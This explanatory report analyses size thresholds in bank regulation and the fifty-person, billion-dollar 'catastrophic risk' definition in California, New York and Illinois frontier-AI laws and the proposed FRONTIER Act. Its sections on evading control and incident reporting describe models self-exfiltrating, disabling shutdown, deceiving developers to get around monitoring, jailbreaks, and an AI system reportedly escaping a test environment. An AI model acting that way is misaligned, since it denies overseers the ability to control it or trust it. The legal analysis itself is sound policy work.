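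Michelle Bowman, who now heads supervision at the Fed and voted for the 2019 rules, disputes the link to deregulation. In September 2026 she announced the first findings of a review the Fed had commissioned from Starling, a consulting firm. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that Bowman said supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022. Examiners believed that doing nothing was safer for them personally than acting and being wrong. Bowman said the delays in acting "were not caused by the regulatory tailoring mandate".

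Senator Elizabeth Warren called the findings an attempt to rewrite history. In a June letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators had already questioned Starling's independence, citing its apparent ties to Randal Quarles, who led the 2019 changes. The Fed did not release the full report in September, which made the findings hard to check. A second report followed on November 30. According to CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026), the second report describes recurring problems in supervision that were not limited to particular officials or policies, and the final report is due in early 2027.

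Both accounts blame slow supervisors, but they disagree about whether the 2019 policies made supervisors slower. Bowman's point that Quarles had left by October 2021 is weak evidence on this, because his rules stayed in force. Even if timid examiners caused all the delay, the bank would still have faced tougher liquidity and capital requirements under the old rules.

### Banks that stop just short

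A threshold can also change the behaviour of firms that never fail. If crossing it costs money, some firms that would have grown slightly past it will stop just below. Economists call the resulting cluster "bunching" and use it to estimate the cost. Suppose a bank could earn an extra $3 million a year by growing from $49.9 billion to $51 billion, but stays where it is. If it is trying to maximize profit, it must expect crossing the threshold to cost at least $3 million a year.

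Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, applied this reasoning to Dodd-Frank's thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion. According to Columbia Business School, they used 19 years of bank reports and found that banks clustered below both thresholds after the act. They found no clusters before the act or at round numbers with no legal significance, such as $20 billion and $40 billion. They estimated that regulation cost a bank 0.41 percent of annual profit at the $10 billion threshold and 0.52 percent at the $50 billion threshold.

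According to the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026), that comes to about $4 million a year for a bank just above $50 billion, and only about $1 million of it is due to the rules that start at $50 billion. These sums are small for a bank of that size, which weakens the claim that the old threshold was a heavy burden.

In a simpler comparison, researchers at the New York Fed looked at banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets, counting each bank once per quarter. According to MReport, the share clustered at the lower end rose from 48 percent in the five years before Dodd-Frank to 77 percent in the five years after. The distribution between $7 billion and $9 billion did not shift in this way. A consultant quoted by MReport thought that banks were delaying crossing the threshold while they prepared for the expense, and had not given up on growth.

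The 2019 rules provided a useful test because they removed one threshold and added others. The Cleveland Fed study, by Jan-Peter Siedlarek and Isabella Wang, covers 2016 to 2023. While the $50 billion threshold was in force, about 75 percent of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below it. This cluster shrank after the threshold was removed, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often. A new cluster appeared just below $100 billion, with a fainter one below $250 billion. Because the clusters moved when the law changed, the law is very probably the cause. There is less evidence at the higher thresholds because few banks are that large. Only four banks grew past $100 billion before the change and five after it, when pandemic savings and inflation were increasing deposits everywhere.

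The best-known study of this kind, *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016), used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. Many French labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees, including a duty to set up a works council, and the number of firms drops sharply at that size. The study estimated that these laws cost affected firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would. It put the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP given France's fairly rigid wages, but at 0.9 percent if wages could adjust freely. The clustering of firms just below 50 employees is easy to see, but the estimate of the harm depends heavily on the model.

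Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues later found that the cluster is much weaker in payroll records than in the headcounts that firms declare for tax. Some French firms that reported 49 employees apparently had more. Bunching in reported figures can therefore reflect either a real decision to stay small or a false report. A bank that turns away deposits to stay under $50 billion is avoiding the rule but not gaming it, because the bank really is smaller and perhaps a little less dangerous.

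Banks can game a size threshold without clustering just below it. Dodd-Frank's stricter rules covered bank holding companies, so a large bank without one could escape them at any size. In 2018 Zions Bancorporation, which had about $65 billion in assets, merged its holding company into its bank and won release from the rules, with its business essentially unchanged. Signature and First Republic had no holding companies either, so a $50 billion threshold would not have brought them under those rules.

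Bunching also cannot show whether a rule is worth its cost, because it measures what firms will give up to avoid the rule, not what the public gains from it. It is not much use where few firms are near the line, as with the $500 million revenue threshold for AI developers. It also reveals nothing about firms that grow too fast to care about the line, such as Silicon Valley Bank, which nearly tripled in size in two years and went straight past $100 billion.

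## The fifty-person, billion-dollar definition in California, New York and Illinois

California's legislators cut the number of victims in their definition of catastrophic AI risk from 100 to 50 in about two months, and the committee papers contain no explanation for the change. New York and Illinois then adopted the same figure. Congress, by contrast, argued for years over whether banks should face stricter rules at $50 billion in assets or at $250 billion.

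### From "mass casualties" to fifty people

State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, used the term "critical harm" and gave no number of people at all. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis from June of that year, lists what the term covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
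- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
- the same amount of harm from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony for a human;
- other grave harms "of comparable severity".

SB 1047 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer unsure what "comparable severity" meant might therefore have had to hold back a product. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out large and expensive models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, but he did not object to the $500 million figure.

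Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the ban and put numbers on both people and property. The figures then changed as follows:

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Property damage | Harms that count together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Related incidents, for cyberattacks |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
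| SB 53, signed September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No single-incident rule |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident |

The committee's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), explains that the threshold is high so that "only the most dire situations are captured". But its discussion of the definition gives no reason for choosing 100 people or $1 billion. The staff's second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), from September, lists thirteen ways the bill had become narrower to satisfy its opponents. The drop from 100 people to 50 is not on the list, presumably because it made the bill broader. It may have been made in exchange for the narrower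 wording elsewhere, but the staff do not say so.

New York seems to have chosen fifty because California had. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amendments replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide from that July, still gave New York's threshold as 100 people.

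### Risk and contribution

No court has yet interpreted the shared definition, so developers and officials have to work out how far each phrase extends. California's act gives a little guidance by requiring courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes" (AGORA's copy). A developer facing a penalty would argue that courts traditionally read penalty provisions narrowly.

The risk has to be "foreseeable and material". On a narrow reading, a risk is foreseeable only if the developer's own tests point to a particular way the harm could happen. A broad reading requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable, as is often true in negligence cases. The broad reading has good support in California. The legislature named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in its findings as dangers of advanced models, which makes it hard for a developer to call them unforeseeable.

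"Material" could mean fairly likely, which would exclude almost every catastrophe, or it could depend on both likelihood and size. The second reading suits a law about rare disasters much better. The Supreme Court took that approach in securities law in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), which weighs the probability of a future event against its magnitude. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 20,000 people. Although unlikely, that amounts to an average of two deaths a year, and a reasonable developer would surely want to plan for it.

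The developer's work must also "materially contribute" to the harm. A developer would like this to mean that the disaster could not have happened without the model. The state could answer that the model only has to make a real difference, for instance by cutting a year of work to a month. Newsom's expert working group on frontier models gave the developer's reading some support by recommending that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what search engines and other earlier technologies pose. But marginal risk is a matter of degree, and a model that makes an already possible attack five times as likely adds a great deal of it.

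Contribution is hardest to judge when someone other than the developer has altered the model. Business groups asked California to exclude models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified from a developer's duties, but the legislature did not add such a clause. New York allows a large developer to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm (the New York State Senate's text), but does not specify when that argument succeeds. The definition also covers the "storage" of a model, so a developer that guards its model badly could count as contributing to what a thief later does with it.

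### Injury, property and the single incident

Summaries of the law often shorten its threshold to "50 deaths", as the committee's own synopsis did in September 2025. This leaves out serious injuries, which outnumber deaths in many disasters. None of the three laws defines "serious injury". Because the phrase appears next to "death", a court could limit it to injuries that threaten life or cause permanent disability. Or it could borrow the standard in California's criminal law, which can treat a concussion or broken bone as a serious bodily injury.

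The definition of catastrophic risk arguably covers even severe psychological harm. It refers to "serious injury", while the legislatures wrote "bodily injury" in their rules on incident reports and "serious physical injury" in the rule on emergencies. Courts often assume that legislators who use different words mean different things. Still, a court would probably be reluctant to find a catastrophe in fifty cases of trauma without physical wounds.

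For the billion-dollar threshold, "property" includes intangible property, which should cover data, software and trade secrets. It is less clear whether lost income counts. A cyberattack might cost companies $200 million in repairs and $1.5 billion in missed sales. On a narrow reading, only the repairs are damage to property, and the attack falls well short of the threshold. The drafting history slightly supports this reading, because the July bill had covered damage to the broader-sounding "rights in money or property". The best argument for counting the missed sales is that the definition excludes falls in the value of equity. Legislators would not have needed that exclusion if they thought purely financial losses never counted.

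The July draft also matters for the single-incident rule because it would have counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", which would easily cover one model defrauding many people in the same way. The legislature deleted those words, and a developer would argue that it meant to exclude such cases. The state could reply that an incident is everything that follows from one cause, so one release of a virus is a single incident even if the deaths occur over a year and in forty countries. That seems right for a pathogen, but it is less convincing for a fraud in which the model approaches each victim separately.

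The state AI laws do not define "incident", and insurers have fought over a similar word, "occurrence". After September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center claimed that the attacks were two occurrences, each insured for up to $3.5 billion. Insurers whose policy form defined the word owed for only one. In 2004 a jury found that the attacks were two occurrences under policies that did not define the word.

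### The three pathways

#### Weapons

The weapons item requires "expert-level assistance", which could mean either information that only a specialist would have or tutoring that corrects a beginner's mistakes. Tutoring may be more useful than a rare fact, and the committee's staff seem to have had it in mind. They contrasted a search engine, which can point to dangerous pathogens, with a model that can guide someone through making one.

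The model must also help with the weapon's "creation or release". A model that helps a group steal a finished weapon or smuggle one across a border may not have helped with either, although a broad reading would treat these as steps toward release. The meaning of "weapon" is also uncertain, because in *Bond* the Supreme Court refused to apply a much more detailed definition of a chemical weapon to a poisoned doorknob. But a court would be unlikely to read the term so narrowly in a case with more than fifty victims.

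#### Unsupervised attacks and crimes

In July 2025 the bill covered any model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted text covers a cyberattack only if the model conducts it with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This is probably the most important narrowing of the definition, because most criminals who use AI will presumably want some control over it.

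If a gang uses a model to break into hospital networks, but picks the targets and approves each ransom demand itself, there is human supervision. On a narrow reading, the attack then falls outside the definition, even though the gang's involvement makes it more dangerous. A broad reading would emphasize the word "meaningful" and require a supervisor who is trying to keep the model's conduct lawful. That fits the purpose of the law, but the text does not require the supervisor to be well-meaning. A more modest argument is that someone who starts an attack and reads a summary the next day was never really supervising it.

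The same item covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Murder and theft require a guilty state of mind, and it is unclear how a prosecutor would prove one for a model. SB 1047 avoided the problem by treating the conduct as if a human had acted "with the requisite mental state", a phrase SB 53 lacks. A developer could therefore argue that an unsupervised model which kills sixty patients by mixing up their medicines has not done anything that would be murder. It would look more like manslaughter, which is not on the list. The state would have to argue that the outward conduct is enough.

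Arson is also missing. The July draft would have included it, because that draft covered any "serious or violent felony". If an unsupervised model sent robots to burn down $2 billion of empty warehouses, the fires would not be murder, assault, extortion or theft, so they would count only if the model also carried out a cyberattack or evaded someone's control. This result was probably unintended.

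The copied list also means different things in different states. In California, assault is an attempt to injure someone violently, while in New York it generally requires an injury. In Illinois it means making someone reasonably fear a battery, so a lawyer could argue from the literal definition that a model which injures people without warning has not assaulted them. A judge would probably read the word more sensibly, but a legislature writing its own list would have been less likely to create the problem.

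#### Evading control

The final item is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The clearest case is a model that copies itself to outside servers or disables the means of shutting it down. A broader reading would include any harmful behaviour the developer tried and failed to stop, even if an ordinary bug caused it. "Evading" suggests something more active than malfunctioning, so the narrower reading is better.

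Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, are a difficult case. A jailbroken model does what its developer forbade, but it is following the instructions of a user who is evading the developer's control. If jailbreaks counted, the item would restore much of the "assist in a cyberattack" language that the legislature removed.

The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds a condition to this item, that the evasion must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". That condition appears instead in the statute's separate definition of a reportable incident, where it applies to deceptive models.

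### The exclusions

SB 1047's exclusion for public information was originally much wider. The bill covered a harm only if it would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The committee's staff pointed out that this might leave out a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot, since its maker could have stabbed people without it. They narrowed the exclusion to information that is publicly accessible anyway.

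They also admitted that the new version had two problems. AI developers might get some of the protection that Section 230, a federal law, gives websites for what other people post. And the information online might have come from an AI model. SB 53 addresses the second problem by requiring a source "other than a foundation model", although it is getting harder to tell who or what wrote a web page.

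The main dispute will be over "substantially similar form". If every step of a recipe for nerve gas appears somewhere in the chemical literature, a developer could argue that the model disclosed nothing new. The better view is that a single set of working instructions is not similar in form to steps scattered across forty papers. Otherwise the exclusion would remove most of what the weapons item covers, since models learn largely from published text.

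The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" clearly covers a lawful military strike planned with a model's help. It is less clear whether it covers a contractor doing the government's work. A separate clause in California's act makes an exception for federal contracts, but only where the act "strictly conflicts" with their terms. That suggests the wider exclusion does not automatically cover contractors. It does not cover state police or foreign governments.

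The definition excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. This exclusion appears redundant, because the definition already requires a material contribution. But courts are reluctant to treat statutory words as redundant, so developers may use the exclusion to argue that the software around the model, such as a hacking tool it operated, was responsible for an attack. The state would answer that the model controlled when and how the tool was used.

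### Critical safety incidents

Developers must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
3. loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
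4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A single victim is enough for the items on weights and loss of control, and the injury need not be serious. Deception can qualify even if nobody is hurt, but the developer has to apply the fifty-person definition to decide whether the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer could treat almost any deception as harmless by that measure. A regulator could answer that a model able to fool its own monitors has shown the ability that makes a loss of control dangerous.

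The July 2025 draft required developers to report all unauthorized access to a model's weights, and losses of control that damaged only property. Oddly, under the enacted version, a developer must report an escaped model that breaks one person's finger, but generally not one that wipes out $900 million of data and hurts nobody. Nor does it have to report the theft of its best model by a foreign intelligence service until somebody is injured, when the warning would be much less useful.

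The business groups told the committee that a developer might not know all the facts within California's 15-day deadline, and the legislature responded by allowing amended reports. New York and Illinois give a developer 72 hours from when it knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to put off a report by continuing to investigate. All three states give a developer 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

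### What depends on each term

The definition of "catastrophic risk" sets the scope of most of the planning duties, including the published framework. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of such risks in its report on each new model, and about every three months it must send the state a summary of any risks from using its models internally. A developer that reads the definition narrowly can therefore write a shorter framework and test for fewer dangers.

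A developer also has some protection if its reading of the definition turns out to be wrong. The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. If a phrase has two plausible meanings, choosing the one that suits the developer may well be reasonable.

All frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold, must report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

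Illinois's annual audits could somewhat discourage narrow readings of the definition, because the auditor will see unredacted documents and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor will also need to decide what counts as a catastrophic risk in order to judge whether a framework covers such risks. But in the text that the Illinois Senate passed, the audit covers the section on frameworks and model reports, not the one on incident reports (the Illinois General Assembly's copy). An auditor could therefore approve a developer's plan for responding to incidents without checking whether the developer had reported them.

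### Is fifty arbitrary?

The figure is arbitrary in that nobody has shown why 51 victims should count and 50 should not. The drafters' only recorded reply, that the threshold should be high, justifies a large number but doesn't explain why it should be 50 rather than 100.

The choice of figure may not matter much for planning. A model that could help someone make a weapon capable of killing 60 people could probably help them kill 600, so a developer would have to plan for it under either figure. Which dangers count depends more on the listed pathways. The opponents seem to have thought so too. In the passages the committee printed in September, the business groups attacked the focus on large companies, the penalties and the "inherently subjective nature" of some terms, but not the number of victims. The fifty-person threshold matters more for an accident with a limited number of possible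 victims, such as a loss of control at a single hospital.

### Everyday harms

A more serious objection is that the definition leaves out most of the harm that AI already does. The committee's staff acknowledged that deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and lost jobs already had "real-world impacts", and described widespread harm from malicious users or loss of control as less established. SB 53 nevertheless deals with the less established harms. A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of vulnerable people to hurt themselves, in separate conversations, would probably not meet the definition.

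The drafters' best answer is that one law need not cover every harm. Their duties add to those in other laws, so a victim of discrimination or fraud loses no existing claim. A narrow law was also easier to pass. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, supported SB 53 after a bill the previous year that it said contained "prescriptive technical mandates". Rare disasters also especially deserve early attention, because a state can study a thousand small frauds and improve its rules, but may not get a second chance after an engineered pandemic.

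Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor in Illinois, made a different argument when the governor signed SB 315, saying that the harms were not theoretical and comparing the law to government safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel, according to the Daily Herald. The comparison is a good argument for regulating AI but a weak one for this definition. Cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, nearly always a few at a time, so a car safety law that covered only crashes with more than fifty victims would miss almost all of those deaths.

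### One text for the whole country

Because New York and Illinois copied California's text, a developer can write one framework for all three states, and Cooley concluded that a harmonized approach to compliance was feasible. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state laws, and matching state laws are closer to that than conflicting ones.

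The drawback of a shared definition is that California's choices now apply, in practice, almost everywhere. New York gave up a rule that had no single-incident requirement, along with its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. All three laws have the same gap for arson and leave "incident" undefined. If the states had chosen different definitions, they might have learned which worked best, although developers would have had to comply with all of them. Now a state that wants to fix a mistake has to depart from the common text or persuade the others to change theirs too. The laws may diverge anyway, because a California court's reading would not bind judges in New York or Illinois. Members of Congress have also begun to borrow the fifty-person and billion-dollar thresholds.

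### Complaints in 2026

Of the three laws, only California's SB 53 was in force during 2026, and no public enforcement case appears to have depended on its definition by early December. The closest thing was a February complaint about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without following that framework, which SB 53 had made legally binding.

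OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not needed, according to AllMind's *OpenAI appears to have violated California's AI safety law*. It said the framework required them only when a model combined high cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked that combination. The argument was therefore about the meaning of OpenAI's own document, and nobody had to show that the model could contribute to a billion-dollar attack. That makes a framework easier to enforce than the definition behind it, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. By August, OpenAI was arguing that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

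State officials have found older laws easier to use. After a security breach involving OpenAI's technology, a coalition of attorneys general demanded information from the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the coalition thought OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. Those laws can apply even when a breach injures nobody.

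There may have been disputes over the definition that the public has not seen. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish summaries of them beginning January 1, 2027, but these will be anonymized and aggregated, so they may not show how any developer interpreted the definition.

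## Liability shields and emergency orders: new uses for the same numbers

Developers in California use the fifty-person, billion-dollar definition to decide what a safety framework has to cover. In 2026 legislators and companies proposed using similar thresholds for other purposes. A bill in Illinois would have protected developers from lawsuits over the largest disasters, and proposals in Congress would let the federal government suspend a model. A definition that works tolerably in a planning law can have strange effects when reused for these purposes.

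### Protection from 100 victims upward

Illinois SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a report on the model. People injured by a careless company can normally recover by proving negligence, but SB 3444 would have required proof that the developer knew of a serious danger and ignored it, which is much harder for an outsider to show.

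The shield covered only harm to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage, so a worse disaster could leave the developer owing less. Suppose that an unsupervised model breaks into a hospital network and disables equipment, killing 90 patients, and that careful testing would have revealed the danger. The families could sue for negligence, and at $2 million per death the developer might owe $180 million. If the same failure killed 110 patients, the developer might owe nothing.

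If the number of victims were close to the threshold, the developer would have a reason to argue for a higher count. SB 3444 did not define "serious injury", and neither do the three state laws. A developer could therefore tell a California court that a broken wrist is not a serious injury and tell an Illinois court that it is, because counting it might bring the total to 100.

Because SB 3444 was a liability shield, the breadth of the rest of its definition would also have blocked more claims. The bill had no single-incident rule, so the losses from a model's many separate frauds would presumably be added together, and the developer could use the total to defeat every claim. The definition also covered unsupervised conduct by a model that would amount to almost any crime if a human did it, including arson and manslaughter, which are missing from California's list.

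An earlier bill in the Illinois General Assembly had used nearly the same numbers, more than 100 people or more than $1 billion, to define a "critical risk", meaning harm that might happen. SB 3444 applied the numbers to liability for harm that had already happened.

### OpenAI's support and the bill's fate

PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes OpenAI's support as a shift from mostly resisting restrictive bills to promoting one that critics considered unusually permissive. OpenAI argued that the bill focused on the most serious risks while keeping the technology available, and that it would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill did offer some consistency, since a developer with a suitable protocol could qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for powerful models or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

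But consistency is an argument for uniform duties and doesn't explain why victims should lose their claims. A better argument for the shield is that it rewards developers for publishing their safety plans. That might have persuaded a legislature in 2023, but by 2026 California already required large developers to publish such plans. Because SB 3444 treated compliance with another state's similar law as compliance with its own requirements, a developer might have gained immunity in Illinois by publishing what California already required.

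The conditions were also fairly easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and security. A developer had to follow it before releasing the model, but the bill did not mention following it afterwards.

The general case for limiting liability is more respectable. A company may be unable to insure against a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and a $500 billion judgment deters it little more than a $50 billion one if either would bankrupt it. The Price-Anderson Act limits the nuclear industry's liability partly for these reasons, but it also arranges compensation for the injured in advance. SB 3444 created no fund, so patients or their families would have borne the loss.

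Anthropic opposed the bill and backed a rival, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (SB 3261), which emphasized disclosure. The two companies were competing over which kind of law Illinois would pass, as well as over the details of a definition.

SB 3444 never reached a vote of the full Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) record shows three extensions of the committee deadline before the bill went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22. The state enacted SB 315 instead. The legislature could technically still revive SB 3444 before its term ends in January 2027.

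### How the FRONTIER Act changes the definition

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' single-incident rule and both severity thresholds, but it changes several other terms:

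| Subject | State laws | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | "Assistance that is not publicly available" with one of these or a "cyber weapon" |
| Unsupervised conduct | No meaningful human "oversight, intervention, or supervision" | No meaningful human "oversight or intervention" |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable even if nobody is hurt |
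| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable even if nobody is hurt |

The federal bill's addition of "cyber weapon" matters most when criminals keep control of the model they use, because California's definition may not cover their attacks. The federal definition could cover an attack if the model helped develop a gang's malicious software. But the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", and a developer could argue that a stolen password or a convincing email is not one.

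Replacing "expert-level" with "not publicly available" changes the test from how skilled the help is to whether someone could have found it elsewhere. The new wording may exclude a model that patiently explains published chemistry to a beginner. The state could argue that advice about one person's failed experiment is not publicly available, even if every fact in it is. That seems right, since a model's ability to correct mistakes may be what makes it dangerous.

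The federal bill's changes to incident reporting would cover thefts and escapes that cause no injuries, which the state laws miss. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Such a loss of control would be reportable under the bill even if it injured no one.

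### "Imminent catastrophic risk" and the power to suspend a model

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines that phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This power would apply to every frontier model developer, including those too small for the bill's heavier duties.

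The wording is broader than it appears, because a catastrophic risk is defined as a foreseeable and material chance of a disaster. If a model has such a chance of helping someone release a pathogen five years from now, the risk is arguably "present" today, even though the harm is not close. On that reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing, and the Secretary could suspend any model that poses a catastrophic risk under the ordinary definition.

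A developer would reply that Congress must have meant something by the word "imminent". It could cite *Bond v. United States*, which gave weight to the ordinary meaning of a defined term. This argument is persuasive, but Congress could prevent the dispute by requiring that the harm itself be likely within a stated period.

An emergency order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary finds in writing that there is no time.
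2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner.
4. Before it lapses, the Secretary can issue a final order with a written finding. The final order lasts 90 days.
5. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, making a new finding each time.

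The timetable constrains the government as well as the developer. If the developer waits until the tenth day to request a hearing and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue a final order. The Secretary cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts.

While an order is provisional, the Secretary's reading of the definition largely controls what happens, because no court can block the order except on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A federal court in Washington can review a final order but can overturn it only if the order is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison.

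#### The only federal route

The bill makes this procedure the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from improvised orders that cite an older statute. The definition also limits the government, because an official acting on that ground has to show a risk that meets the severity threshold through one of the listed pathways.

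The exclusivity rule has a limited reach because it depends on the official's reason for acting. It would not necessarily stop an agency from using another statute against a model that threatened 30 people, if that statute gave the agency the power. It also would not bar a restriction based mainly on fraud or export controls. An official could therefore try to avoid the procedure by describing a catastrophic danger as something else. The bill makes this harder by covering actions taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of imminent catastrophic risk, but a court would still have to determine the official's real reason.

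### When benefits outweigh the danger

The bill would have outside auditors, called independent verification organizations, apply a different test to the largest developers. They would judge whether a developer had reduced risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 50,000 people, an average of 50 deaths a year. If auditors expect its medical uses to save 500 lives a year, the model could pass even if the developer had a cheap way to make it safer. An equally dangerous model with no medical use might fail. Weighing benefits is reasonable, since almost any useful technology carries some risk, but the test allows a popular product to be more dangerous than an unpopular one. It also weighs benefits to customers against harm to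 people who may never have used the model.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a model even if its benefits outweighed its risk, as long as that risk was imminent and catastrophic. An auditor that found a model's protections inadequate in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The bill would also make licensed auditors immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk that materialized in a model they had assessed. The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This recreates the anomaly in SB 3444. An auditor whose carelessness contributed to 40 deaths could face ordinary claims, but the same auditor would be immune after 60 deaths in a single incident. The sponsors may have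 worried that nobody would audit a frontier model without immunity. That would be a reason to protect auditors after accidents of any size, or to require insurance, but not to protect them less after smaller accidents.

### What would happen to the state definitions

Federal preemption means that a federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Obernolte and Trahan had proposed broader preemption in June, in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors then spent seven weeks revising the proposal and narrowed its preemption.

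The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still pass laws to protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause was aimed at. The sponsors plainly meant to displace existing state obligations, though a state might argue that these were not "new".

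Under preemption, the severity threshold also affects which rules states can impose. The transparency clause covers disclosures about "catastrophic risks", so a state could perhaps still require reports on models that might kill 20 people, fewer than the federal threshold. Lowering that threshold to 20 would make developers plan for more dangers but would also displace more state law. The incident-reporting clause leaves states less room because it covers safety incidents generally.

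Obernolte's office presented the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The three enacted laws already share a definition, which weakens that argument. The argument is stronger for future laws, because the next state doesn't have to copy California. Opponents worried about losing state protections before the federal replacement had been shown to work. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption. California's law already protects whistleblowers, and the paper pointed out that the bill gave them no way to report violations.

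### Anthropic's draft and the "body count"

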